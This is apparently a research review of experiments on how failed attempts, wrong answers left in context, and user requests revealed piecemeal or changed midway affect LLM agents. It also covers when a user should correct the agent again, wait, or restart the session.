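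One experiment compared agents that kept their full history with agents whose history was cut back to the latest round each time it reached 12 rounds. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with the full history and 68.9 with periodic clearing, while GPT-4o mini averaged 64.6 and 71.1. The difference was greatest in the maze, where Qwen3-8B scored 39 with the full history and 83 with clearing, perhaps because imitating earlier attempts is especially harmful when the agent needs to try a new path.

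Clearing also shortens the context and removes useful information, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from less copying. In ALFWorld, GPT-4o mini did better with the full history, scoring 62.0 against 54.5 with clearing. Wan and colleagues also describe failures in which the agent needed information from early in the task that clearing had removed.

Context preference learning is a training method that aims to make a model imitate its history less without discarding that history. At the same point in a task, the model produces one action with a long history and another with only the last six rounds. The model is then trained to prefer the action from the shorter history. The method needs no human examples and no information about which action was better.

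After this training, Qwen3-8B's average rose from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history and from 68.9 to 72.5 with periodic clearing. Llama-3.1-8B's average barely changed, going from 48.3 to 47.9 with the full history and from 59.2 to 59.8 with clearing. The experiments covered only agents acting alone, with no human corrections.

### Larger models and reasoning

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues used simple arithmetic to test whether a larger model ignores its earlier mistakes. They gave the model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and had the model keep a running total of the numbers. They replaced its earlier answers with made-up ones, a chosen share of which were wrong.

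Sinha and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model had changed the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake carried forward didn't count as a new one. The models were still less accurate at turn 100 the more errors the history contained. The researchers call this "self-conditioning" and suggest that it comes from training models to produce likely continuations of a text, since a text full of errors is likely to continue with more of them.

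Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, became less accurate as the researchers added errors to the history. When the history was correct, these models were almost perfect at turn 100, so length was no longer a problem for them.

Reasoning did remove the effect in the Qwen3 models. They have a thinking mode, in which reinforcement learning has trained them to write out their reasoning before each answer. In this mode, their accuracy stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught the thinking models to aim for correct answers instead of likely ones. It may also help that the context left out their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approached each turn afresh.

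This is the strongest reason to doubt that failed attempts do much harm to current agents, most of which use models trained to reason. But the test is far from real work. The thinking models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, whereas an agent debugging a program often has to look at what it tried before. The task also gave the models no feedback to learn from, such as an error message or a user's objection. The arithmetic also matters. Serval notes that performance held up on its own test, in which the model only added one to a count, but not on this running total, because each turn here required both looking up a number and adding it.

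### Wrong answers from the user or the model

Users sometimes suggest a wrong answer or fail to notice that the model has given one. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) compared these two situations. In the first, the user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer. In the second, the conversation shows the model giving a wrong answer one or more times before the user repeats the question. The table gives accuracy on 43 problems about shapes.

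| Model | No wrong answer in context | Model's wrong answer, given twice | User's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

Nam and colleagues report average drops of 38% on these problems and 40% in coding, relative to the original accuracy. The drop on these problems varied widely between models. After two wrong answers of their own, GPT-4.1 lost 64% of its accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 6%. Claude lost more, 19%, after a wrong suggestion from the user. The coding figure comes from problems that each model had already failed once, so it may not apply to problems that the model can normally solve.

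When small models answered wrongly, they mostly repeated the wrong answer they had seen. On four-option science questions, the researchers chose a wrong option at random and put it in the context ten times as the model's own answer. That option then made up between 75% and 99% of the wrong answers that seven open models gave, compared with about 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Accuracy also fell further when the mistake was repeated. In three of these models, it fell by 10% to 42% after one mistake and by 24% to 62% after five.

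Models can copy a correct example just as readily. The researchers gave them working but unusual solutions to five programming problems. When the solution was presented as the user's suggestion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the same approach in all 50 attempts on four of the five problems, although it had never used that approach unprompted. A model may therefore follow a user's proposed approach even when it would have found a better one on its own.

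Deference to users explains only part of this. On controversial claims, the models switched sides in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18% when it came from the user.

The simulated users in these experiments never told a model that it was wrong, so the results show what can happen when a mistake goes uncorrected, not how a model responds to a correction. They apply most directly to a user who misdiagnoses a bug or asks the agent to build on faulty code.

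Nam and colleagues tried to make models more resistant to wrong answers in the context by putting made-up ones into the prompts during reinforcement learning and rewarding the model for answering correctly. When the context contained wrong answers, small models trained this way were more accurate than models with ordinary training, on average by 43% if the mistakes were the model's and by 60% if they were the user's.

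Some of that advantage exists because ordinary training made a model worse. On one set of science questions that included a wrong suggestion from the user, Qwen2.5-3B scored 71.6% before any training, 14.4% after ordinary training and 91.5% after training with errors. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, gained about 20 points on questions about people's thoughts and motives but nothing on logical reasoning. Training with errors also didn't reliably help models correct themselves over several attempts. An agent that can't fix a bug has to find a new solution as well as disregard the wrong one.

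### Lessons stored from earlier tasks

Some agents save notes for later tasks, so the effects of a failure can outlast the conversation. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) compared full records of past attempts with rules the agent inferred from them. Across three models and three environments, agents succeeded in 53.5% of new tasks with the records, 49.0% with the rules and 49.3% with both. They did best, at 59.9%, when they kept the records, used them to write new advice for a task if it seemed worthwhile, and then discarded the advice.

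One possible reason is that a wrong rule leads to bad attempts, and the agent later infers the same wrong rule from them. The researchers call this "error reproduction", but their evidence for it is only a correlation between the success rates associated with older and newer rules.

A small controlled test suggests that correct rules help an agent more than wrong ones hurt it. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, the agent succeeded on 23% without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with wrong ones. The difference between wrong rules and no rules is a single task. The rules all concerned other tasks and involved no human corrections, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of a failed attempt in the current conversation.

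### When a failed attempt is worth keeping

An agent can learn from failures if it writes down what went wrong. The same study included Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes comments on its own attempts and reads them later. Its average success rate was 52.9%, compared with 40.6% for a standard agent that kept no such notes. The best-performing agents chose to write their advice by analysing failed attempts for things to avoid in 14% to 29% of tasks, depending on the model and environment.

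In the CSV session, the first JSON exporter crashed because it didn't convert dates to text. An agent with no record of that could easily make the same mistake again. The record only needs to include the cause of the crash, and leaving out the faulty code should be safer for a small model prone to copying.

A description of the failure works best when the agent can work out the fix from it alone, as when a call lacks a required argument. Gumaan expects it to work less well when a particular value is wrong, because the agent may need to see exactly what it wrote. An agent also needs to know about failed actions that changed something, such as a command that stopped after moving half the files. In ALFWorld, the inserted failures left the game unchanged, so the agent lost nothing by not knowing about them.

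Keeping the full error is probably the better default for a model that reasons before each action, because the evidence of harm is weakest for such models and the error may contain the answer. Removing the error from the conversation also doesn't fix faulty code that is still in a file.

### What a user's objection might change

None of these experiments had a person correct an agent's mistakes. Agents that failed got an automatic error message or no comment, or they were working with a simulated user who didn't notice the failure. A user's objection might work better than an error message, because it can contain information the agent can't get any other way.

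Gumaan's results give some reason to doubt that an objection without such information would help a very small model. In one test, the office tool falsely reported that the faulty call had succeeded. Five of the six models repeated the call about as often after the real error message as after this false report, or more often. If they respond to "that's wrong" in the same way, the objection would do little to stop them from repeating the failed attempt.

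If the user's correction includes what to do instead, the model has something other than its failed attempts to copy. For example, when an agent keeps separating values with commas, "the file needs semicolons between values" puts the right separator in the conversation. If the user writes only "the separator is still wrong," the comma is still the only separator there.

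## Experiments on tasks revealed in pieces or changed midway

The effect of a message like "the file needs semicolons between values" depends on what the user has already told the agent. If the user never specified a separator, the message adds information the task requires, and the agent would probably have failed without it. If the user already asked for semicolons, the message repeats an instruction. If the user originally asked for commas, the message reverses that instruction, and some of the finished work is now wrong.

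An experiment can compare success after such a message with two baselines, one where the message is never sent and one where the first request already includes all of the message's content.

value of the information = success with the message midway − success without the message

cost of the delay = success with everything at the start − success with the message midway

An agent that receives information the task requires will nearly always do much better than one that never receives it, even if agents handle interruptions badly. To show whether the user would have done better to say everything at the start, an experiment has to measure how much is lost by giving the information late. A message that only repeats earlier instructions adds no information, so the run without it is also the run in which the user said everything at the start. Any drop below that baseline is harm from the message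 itself.

### Splitting a request into pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete requests into pieces, which they call shards, to measure how much performance drops when details arrive late. One request asks how long Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Its first shard asks only when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight. Later shards give the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate.

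The requests covered six tasks: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, arithmetic word problems, captions for tables, and summaries of about twenty documents. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation. Nobody told the tested model that more information was coming. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had no shards left, so the model often had several chances to answer, whereas it had only one when it received the whole request at once.

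Splitting a request changes its wording and could lose information. As a control, the researchers gave each model all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list. The 15 models kept an average of 95.1% of their original performance with the list but lost 39% when the shards came one at a time, so rewording explains little of the loss. The table shows how much the loss varied between tasks.

| Model and task | Original request | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
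|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Python | 78.0 | 76.2 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tool calls | 95.4 | 96.0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1, Python | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4.1, tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Python | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, tool calls | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |

Stronger models lost about as large a share of their performance as weaker ones, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. The number of pieces mattered little in a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, where results were already much less reliable when the researchers split a request into only two pieces.

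Translation was an exception. When the user revealed a ten-sentence German document two sentences at a time, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini did worse than when it got the whole document at once. A new sentence doesn't make the translation of an earlier one wrong, whereas a new fact about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. By the same reasoning, asking an agent for a second, unrelated export should cause less trouble than asking for a different separator in the export it has just written.

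### Lost aptitude and lost reliability

Each model attempted each request ten times in each format. Laban and colleagues used the spread of the ten scores to divide the loss into two parts:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is how well a model performs in its good runs, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs on the same request. When models received requests in pieces instead of all at once, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. The gap averaged about 50 points when requests came in pieces.

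The models could therefore still complete most of the tasks some of the time. But the measures may overstate how much of the loss is due to unreliability, because four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers. On those tasks, any drop from always correct to sometimes correct counts entirely as lost reliability, whatever caused it. If a model goes from ten correct answers out of ten to five, for example, its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100.

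Making the models less random did not solve the problem. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability on complete requests from 17.8 to 2.8, but unreliability stayed at around 30 when requests were revealed in pieces. A small difference in an early reply can change all the later ones.

The researchers concluded from the transcripts that models often attempted a full answer too soon, filled the gaps with guesses, and then relied on those attempts after the user had supplied the real details. Later answers also became longer and more cluttered. This resembles how models copied failed attempts in the experiments on error messages, but here the evidence comes from patterns in transcripts. The researchers did not test whether removing the early answers changed the results.

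### Repeating the earlier pieces

Two other formats repeated what the user had already said. In one, every message restated all the earlier pieces and added a new one. In the other, the pieces came one at a time and a final message restated them all. The table shows average scores on the four tasks whose answers are either right or wrong.

| Format | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 86.8 | 93.0 |
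| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One at a time, each message repeating the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One at a time, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating the earlier pieces in every message recovered 31% of GPT-4o-mini's loss and 18% of GPT-4o's. Restating them in a final message recovered about half of the loss in both models, but a real user can't know which message will be the last.

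The final restatement and the single message both give the model every piece at once, just before it answers. But with the earlier conversation still in the context, GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower and GPT-4o scored 14 points lower. This is direct evidence that leaving a conversation in place can hurt performance even after the user has restated the whole task. It doesn't show whether the drop came from the model's early guesses, the extra length or something else, and both models are now old.

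### A mismatch of intent

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the idea that the models are unreliable. In their view, the models misread what the user means. A user who ignores an answer and adds another detail may be unhappy with that answer, but a model can take the silence as approval. Liu and colleagues express the probability of a response R, given a conversation C, as a sum over the user's possible intents I:

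P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

P(R | I) reflects how well the model carries out a task it has understood, and P(I | C) reflects how well it infers the task from the conversation. They argue that only the inference gets worse in a conversation. Short messages leave out information, so the model guesses what an average user would want. Neither larger models nor better training can recover what the user never said.

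Their remedy is a mediator, a second model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the assistant. It follows written guidelines, which another model derived by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message attempts at the same problems. They tested it on the four tasks with right and wrong answers, revealing the pieces in a logical order so that a confusing sequence could not explain the losses in performance.

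| Model | Complete request | One piece at a time | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

GPT-5.2's score fell even more than GPT-4o-mini's, so the problem persisted in a much newer model. (The published average for GPT-5.2 on complete requests is 92.7%, but its four task scores average 91.1%.) Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main cause, because a memory tool that retrieved facts from earlier in the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 56.5%.

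The mediator's success fits the idea of a mismatch, but the argument about missing information doesn't fit the test, because the user has normally revealed every piece by the last message. The 2025 control showed that models do well when the same pieces arrive as a list. The mediator also keeps the assistant from seeing its own earlier replies, and one of the guidelines is to take details only from the user. The improvement could therefore come as much from removing old guesses as from understanding the user better.

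In the 2025 results, models lost about 40% of their performance. Liu and colleagues cite a relative loss of about 60% in models of all sizes as a sign that scale can't help, but 60% is roughly the share of performance that models kept. Although the loss was similar across models, that doesn't show that training can't reduce it.

### Training models to use the pieces

Training can remove most of the performance loss in small models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) note in *FOUND IN CONVERSATION* that a model that fails when a task arrives in pieces often succeeds when it gets all the pieces in one message. They use the model's behavior with the single message to teach it to handle the separate pieces.

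The model first learns from example conversations to wait or ask for details while information is missing. It then goes through whole conversations, writing its own replies. At the last message, training adjusts the probabilities the model gives to each token of the final answer to match those from the original model, rather than a stronger one, when it sees all the pieces in one message.

| Model | All pieces in one message, before training | One piece at a time, before training | One piece at a time, after training |
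|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% |

On arithmetic word problems, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message accuracy. But training lowered the smallest model's accuracy with all the pieces in one message from 60.2% to 52.6%. With a little extra training, the improvement carried over to database queries and tool calls. On database queries, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 31.4% to 62.0%, close to its 65.4% with a single message.

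Learning to wait accounted for only part of the improvement. Llama-3.1-8B made about 40% of its total gain in the first stage, reaching 55.6%. Instructing a model to wait until it had all the information, without training, made little difference or lowered accuracy.

Chen and colleagues describe the gap as behavioral, and their results are the best evidence that training alone can close it. In their main experiments, the simulated user was cooperative and only added details. In a small additional test, the user stated false values and corrected them later, and the trained Llama-3.1-8B was about as accurate as with the cooperative user. Nobody has shown that their training method works for large models or for agents on long tasks.

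*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) extends the original approach to users who revise their request or change its direction. It scores final answers as the original tests do, and reports substantial drops in several model families.

### Web tasks interrupted midway

An agent's earlier actions can leave changes on a website as well as text in the conversation. Zou and colleagues built InterruptBench from 165 web tasks, including shopping, editing a code project and finding routes on a map. A language model rewrote each request so that it was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive, and wrote follow-up messages that restored the original request. The agent started on the altered request and received a follow-up message partway through, by default after 60% of the number of actions it had taken in an uninterrupted run.

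In one experiment, the agent received up to three messages that mixed additions, revisions and retractions. The table shows the share of tasks it completed.

| Model | No messages | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.45% | 21.21% | 36.36% | 41.82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.24% | 15.15% | 33.33% | 41.21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.45% | 19.39% | 33.33% | 38.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.85% | 12.12% | 21.21% | 20.61% |
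| Qwen3-235B | 4.24% | 11.52% | 18.79% | 23.64% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.03% | 11.52% | 12.73% | 13.94% |

The researchers designed every message to be essential and judged all the runs by the user's final request. An agent without the messages was working on the wrong task, so its 5% is almost no evidence of how well it works undisturbed. The agent never got the full, correct request at the start of a run. The experiment therefore measures the value of the information but not the effect of the delay, so it doesn't show that interruptions themselves help.

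DeepSeek's score fell from 21.21% to 20.61% at the third message, a difference of one task out of 165. That is weak evidence for Zou and colleagues' interpretation that later updates can interfere with earlier ones. It is more concerning that DeepSeek gained nothing from a message that was supposed to be essential, while Sonnet gained almost eight points.

In separate runs with a single interrupting message, Opus completed 55% of tasks after an addition, 54% after a revision and 52% after a retraction. Without the message, it completed 13%, 2% and 30%, respectively. For many of the retractions, the agent could evidently satisfy the final request without being told that the user had dropped a condition.

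Those tasks give a rough idea of the harm that an unnecessary message can do. Across the six models, there were 203 cases in which an agent succeeded without the retraction. In 45 of them, or 22%, it failed after receiving it. Some of these failures may be chance, because an agent doesn't always succeed twice at the same task. (The counts follow the labels defined in the main text, which agree with the published success curves. The captions in the appendix swap two of the labels.)

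The effect of timing is less clear. Opus succeeded in 47% of tasks when the message came after 20% of the original run and in 57% when it came after 80%, which does not support the idea that late messages are worse. Zou and colleagues report that weaker models did worse with late messages. But three rows of results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical in every column, almost certainly because of a copying error, so that conclusion is unreliable.

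An agent can receive a correction but fail to redo the work it affects, as happened in one run of a map task. The user asked whether walking or driving to Carnegie Mellon University would take longer, and by how much. After the agent had entered downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point on a map site and requested the route, the user said the trip should start from Randyland, an art museum in the same city. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" field and reported travel times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, the agent changed the field and calculated both routes again before answering.

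The benchmark calls this message an addition, but for the agent it was a reversal, because it had already filled in a starting point.

### Changing a problem while the model is reasoning

Current coding tools wait at least until an agent finishes its current step before delivering a message. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested what happens when a message arrives while the model is still reasoning. They altered mathematics and programming problems, let the model start on the altered version, and then inserted a correction that restored the original. They also gave the models the original problems from the start, so their experiment, unlike InterruptBench, measures how the delay affects performance.

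Here too, the models needed the correction, and without it they got almost none of the original answers right. With it, they were still up to 60% less accurate than when they had the right problem from the start, and accuracy fell most when the correction arrived late in their reasoning. The experiment used open models, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, because companies don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning of their commercial models.

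The researchers call one common failure self-doubt. In one programming problem, a jury scores bands from 0 to y, and the correction changes the lowest score to 1. The model noticed the correction, reread the original statement, and went back and forth over which one to believe. When the correction came 30% of the way through the reasoning, GPT-5 labelled about 80% of the errors as involving self-doubt. Self-doubt was much rarer in gpt-oss than in the other models. All the models had received a system prompt telling them to expect updates from the user and to use them.

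Wu and colleagues then added a few sentences after the correction, written as if the model had confirmed that it came from the user. This removed the loss on two easier mathematics tests and reduced it on competition mathematics and programming. The models' difficulty was therefore partly in accepting the correction and partly in using it. The finding may not apply to ordinary user messages, which are separate and labelled with their sender. When the researchers inserted the correction as a new user message, the models did slightly worse than with the added sentences but better than with the bare correction.

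### Coding agents with simulated users

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 difficult coding tasks, giving them either the complete request at the start or a gradual version. In the gradual version, a simulated user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's files, and raises further requirements and objections one at a time. This user is an impatient expert, modelled on the most common type of user in the SWE-chat logs. The final code has to pass the same checks in both versions. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 50.7% with complete requests to 26.7% with gradual ones, and GPT-5.5's fell from 48.0% to 24.7%, averaged over two models playing the user. The agents also needed over three times as many steps with gradual requests.

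These drops are about as large as those in the 2025 experiment, but another comparison suggests that the gradual requests caused only a small part of them. The researchers replaced the expert with a neutral user who stated the requirements when asked and sent about half as many messages. In the table, Claude Opus 4.7 plays both users.

| Agent's model | All requirements at the start | Neutral user | Demanding expert |
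|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% |

For the two best models, most of the drop appeared with the neutral user, who in a published example gave the full specification in the first message. The expert lowered success by only three to five more tasks out of 75. Something else about the set-up must have caused the rest of the drop. One possible cause is that the simulated users left out details, since about 12% of the labels GPT-5.5 gave to failed runs were for a requirement the user had never mentioned.

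About a third of the labels were for requirements the user had mentioned earlier but the agent never implemented, as one would expect if older instructions get lost as messages accumulate. Another third were for technical bugs. Agents also write bugs when they have every requirement at the start, so the labels can't show what caused the drop.

More exchanges with the expert did not consistently raise the agent's success rate. When GPT-5.5 played the expert instead of Claude Opus 4.7, it had nearly 12 exchanges with Opus 4.8 instead of seven and looked through the agent's files far more often. Opus 4.8's success rate rose from 22.7% to 30.7%. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute such gains to more detailed criticism and more complete requirements. Sonnet 4.6 also had nearly twice as many exchanges with GPT-5.5 as with Opus 4.7, but its success rate fell slightly, from 20.0% to 17.6%.

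*SWE-Together*, one of two benchmarks that use requests from real sessions, has 109 tasks. Stronger agents generally completed more of them and needed fewer interventions. As with session logs, this doesn't show that interventions do harm.

Kim and colleagues replayed 58 of those tasks with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They scored each model on the share of the user's goals it met, with a penalty for needing more messages than the real session. In 35 of the tasks, no request depended on what happened during the session. In the other 23, some requests did, such as a fix that the user wanted only after a test failed. GPT-6 Sol ranked first of five models on the 35 tasks and fourth on the 23, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did the reverse. GPT-6 Sol also ranked first when the opening request was detailed and third when it was brief.

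Current models may therefore differ in how well they handle requirements that come up late. But the groups contain different tasks, and each model attempted each task only once, so the rankings could change with another sample. The rankings also don't measure how much any model would have gained from having every requirement at the start.

Kim and colleagues found frequent errors in the simulated users. In 70.2% of replays, a simulated user modelled on the demanding expert asked for work that the real user had never wanted, and their own simulator did so in 52.2%. The SWE-Together simulator, by contrast, let the agent carry on at least once where the real user had stepped in, in 96.1% of its replays.

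## When to correct again, wait or start over

A user partway through a session can't go back and put every requirement in the first message. When the agent goes wrong, the user can correct it again, wait to see whether it fixes the problem itself, return to an earlier point in the conversation, or start a new one.

### The two-corrections rule

Anthropic's guide to Claude Code recommends correcting the agent as soon as it goes off track. If two corrections of the same problem fail, the guide recommends clearing the conversation with /clear, because failed approaches now clutter the context, and writing a better first prompt that uses what the user has learned. The guide says a clean session with a better prompt "almost always outperforms" a long one full of corrections, but it gives no data for this.

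Clearing the conversation removes the failed attempts, and the better prompt adds information that the first one lacked. Both probably matter. When Laban and colleagues restated every requirement at the end of an existing conversation, two GPT models recovered only about half of the performance they had lost by getting the requirements in pieces.

The /clear command resets the agent's context but leaves the project's files unchanged, so any faulty code the agent has written will still be there when the new conversation starts.

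Also, the two-corrections rule applies to repeated failures on one problem, not to changes of plan. It would not have applied in the CSV session, because each of the user's three corrections concerned something new and the agent carried it out.

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found that six of nine coding agents, including Codex and OpenHands, default to refining a failed attempt, with the results of earlier steps still in context, instead of starting a new one. This works better only if feedback on a failed attempt is more useful than an independent new attempt.

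### A formula for repeated attempts

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, offers a simple model of what failed attempts cost. Suppose an agent's first attempt succeeds with probability p0. Later attempts in the same conversation succeed with a lower probability, p1, because the earlier failure is still in the context. The agent fails at all K attempts only if the first one fails and the other K − 1 fail too, so:

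P(success within K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p0)(1 − p1)^(K−1)

If the user clears the context before each attempt and the attempts are independent, p1 equals p0 and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p0)^K. In this model, clearing therefore raises the chance of success whenever there are at least two attempts and p1 would otherwise be below p0.

Yang applies the formula to Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, which describes a commercial coding agent's results on 500 real software issues. The agent solved 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. With p0 = 0.761, p1 = 0.113 and K = 3, the formula gives 1 − 0.239 × 0.887² = 0.812. If the three attempts were independent, the result would be 1 − 0.239³ = 0.986. On this reading, a single failure cuts the agent's chance of success from 76.1% to 11.3%. This drop is much larger than the one in the ALFWorld error-insertion experiment,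 where up to three failed actions lowered the agent's score by less than nine points.

The close match is not evidence for the model, because Yang solved for the value of p1 that makes the formula produce 0.812. Yang also assumes that the three attempts shared a context, but Verdent says only that they were consecutive.

Differences in task difficulty could produce the same figures even if the context did no harm. Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, an agent always solves 693, never solves 171, and solves each of the other 136 half the time. With a clean context for every attempt, it would solve an average of 761 tasks on the first attempt (693 + 68) and 812 within three attempts (693 + 119), matching Verdent's 76.1% and 81.2%.

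Yang's paper also includes results for two agents that started afresh on every attempt. The last column of the table is a new calculation that fits the formula to those results as Yang fitted it to Verdent's.

| Agent | Solved on first attempt | Solved within five | Expected if independent | p1 implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USEagent | 33.2% | 49.5% | 86.7% | 6.8% |
| OpenHands | 26.8% | 44.1% | 79.0% | 6.5% |

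These agents had no failed attempts in their contexts, so the last column does not show that failed attempts severely harmed performance. Yang attributes their shortfall to task difficulty, and the same explanation may hold for Verdent.

Larger datasets support that explanation. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs by four combinations of model and harness. They measured how similar the outcomes of repeated attempts at the same task were, on a scale where 1 means all attempts at a task end the same way. Every combination scored at least 0.71. A second attempt often fails because the task is too hard for the agent, whatever the context contains.

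### Fresh starts on small and large tasks

A fairer test gives the same model the same problems and varies only what happens after a failure. *The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025) did this with HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. After some failed attempts, a model either kept debugging in the same conversation or started again with only the original problem statement. All six models compared did better with fresh starts, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.56% to 82.82%. The fresh starts reused the original prompt, so a better prompt can't explain this gain.

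Adnan and Kuhn chose when to start fresh based on how quickly debugging became less effective. Most models lost 60% to 80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts, which is close to Anthropic's limit of two corrections. But the decline alone is weak evidence that a cluttered context caused it, because models solve the easier problems first, leaving the harder ones.

These were mostly small or older models, and restarting a short function wastes very little work. But an agent in a large project has to find the relevant files again after restarting. Srinivasan and colleagues estimated the effect of this lost work by recombining recorded runs. They let each run reach 20,000 tokens, then either continued it or replaced it with another recorded attempt at the same task, under a shared limit of 75,000 tokens. They replaced the half of the runs that a statistical model rated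 most likely to fail.

| Harness and model | Solved by continuing | Solved with restarts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.15% | 41.53% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.71% | 20.66% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.19% | 20.16% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.05% | 35.76% |

The comparisons also varied the token limit and the share of runs to restart, making 224 in total. Continuing was better than restarting in 216 of them, taking both success and cost into account. Seven were ties, and in the remaining one restarting raised the success rate by 0.003 percentage points at a higher cost.

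Restarting did badly partly because the replacement had only 55,000 tokens left. The predictions also ranked successful attempts above failed attempts at the same task only about half the time, no better than chance.

A user who isn't short of tokens would lose less by starting over, because a new attempt with no token limit is about as likely to succeed as the one it replaces. Someone who has read the agent's code may also be a better judge than a model that mostly counted the agent's actions. Nobody corrected the agents in these runs, so the comparison is weak evidence about conversations full of failed corrections.

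### The continue-or-restart criterion

The small and large tasks give opposite answers because the right choice depends on two probabilities. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, state the condition for restarting:

P(a fresh attempt succeeds with the remaining budget) > P(the current attempt succeeds if it continues)

The budget can be tokens, calls to the model or the user's time. Knowing that the current attempt will probably fail isn't enough to justify a restart, because a new attempt may also fail.

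They use this to work out the value of an alarm that triggers restarts. Let q be the probability that the current attempt would succeed if left alone, and p the probability that a fresh one would succeed with the remaining budget. The alarm catches a share τ of the attempts that would fail and wrongly stops a share φ of those that would succeed. The change in the success rate is then:

gain = (1 − q) × τ × p − q × φ × (1 − p)

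The first term is the share of attempts that a restart turns from failure to success, and the second is the share that it turns from success to failure. Suppose half of all attempts would succeed, and the alarm correctly identifies 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures. The gain is then 0.5p − 0.05. If fresh attempts never succeed (p = 0), restarting on the alarm lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points. If they succeed 80% of the time (p = 0.8), it raises the rate by 35 points. The same reasoning applies to a user who is good at recognizing sessions that will fail.

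How long an attempt has been running isn't enough on its own to decide whether to stop it. Suppose an agent has made 16 calls without finishing a task. If it always needs 17, it will succeed on the next call. If it always finishes either quickly or never, the attempt will not succeed.

Jain and Vedam carried out 194 runs on 19 issues from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. In the first part, two models attempted seven of the issues five times each, with up to 30 calls per attempt. The researchers used these runs to calculate what would happen if an agent that hadn't finished after 16 calls started again with the remaining 14. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate would have risen from 82.86% to 85.14%, with the entire gain coming from one failed run. DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate would have fallen from 68.57% to 26.29%, because it often needed more than 16 calls.

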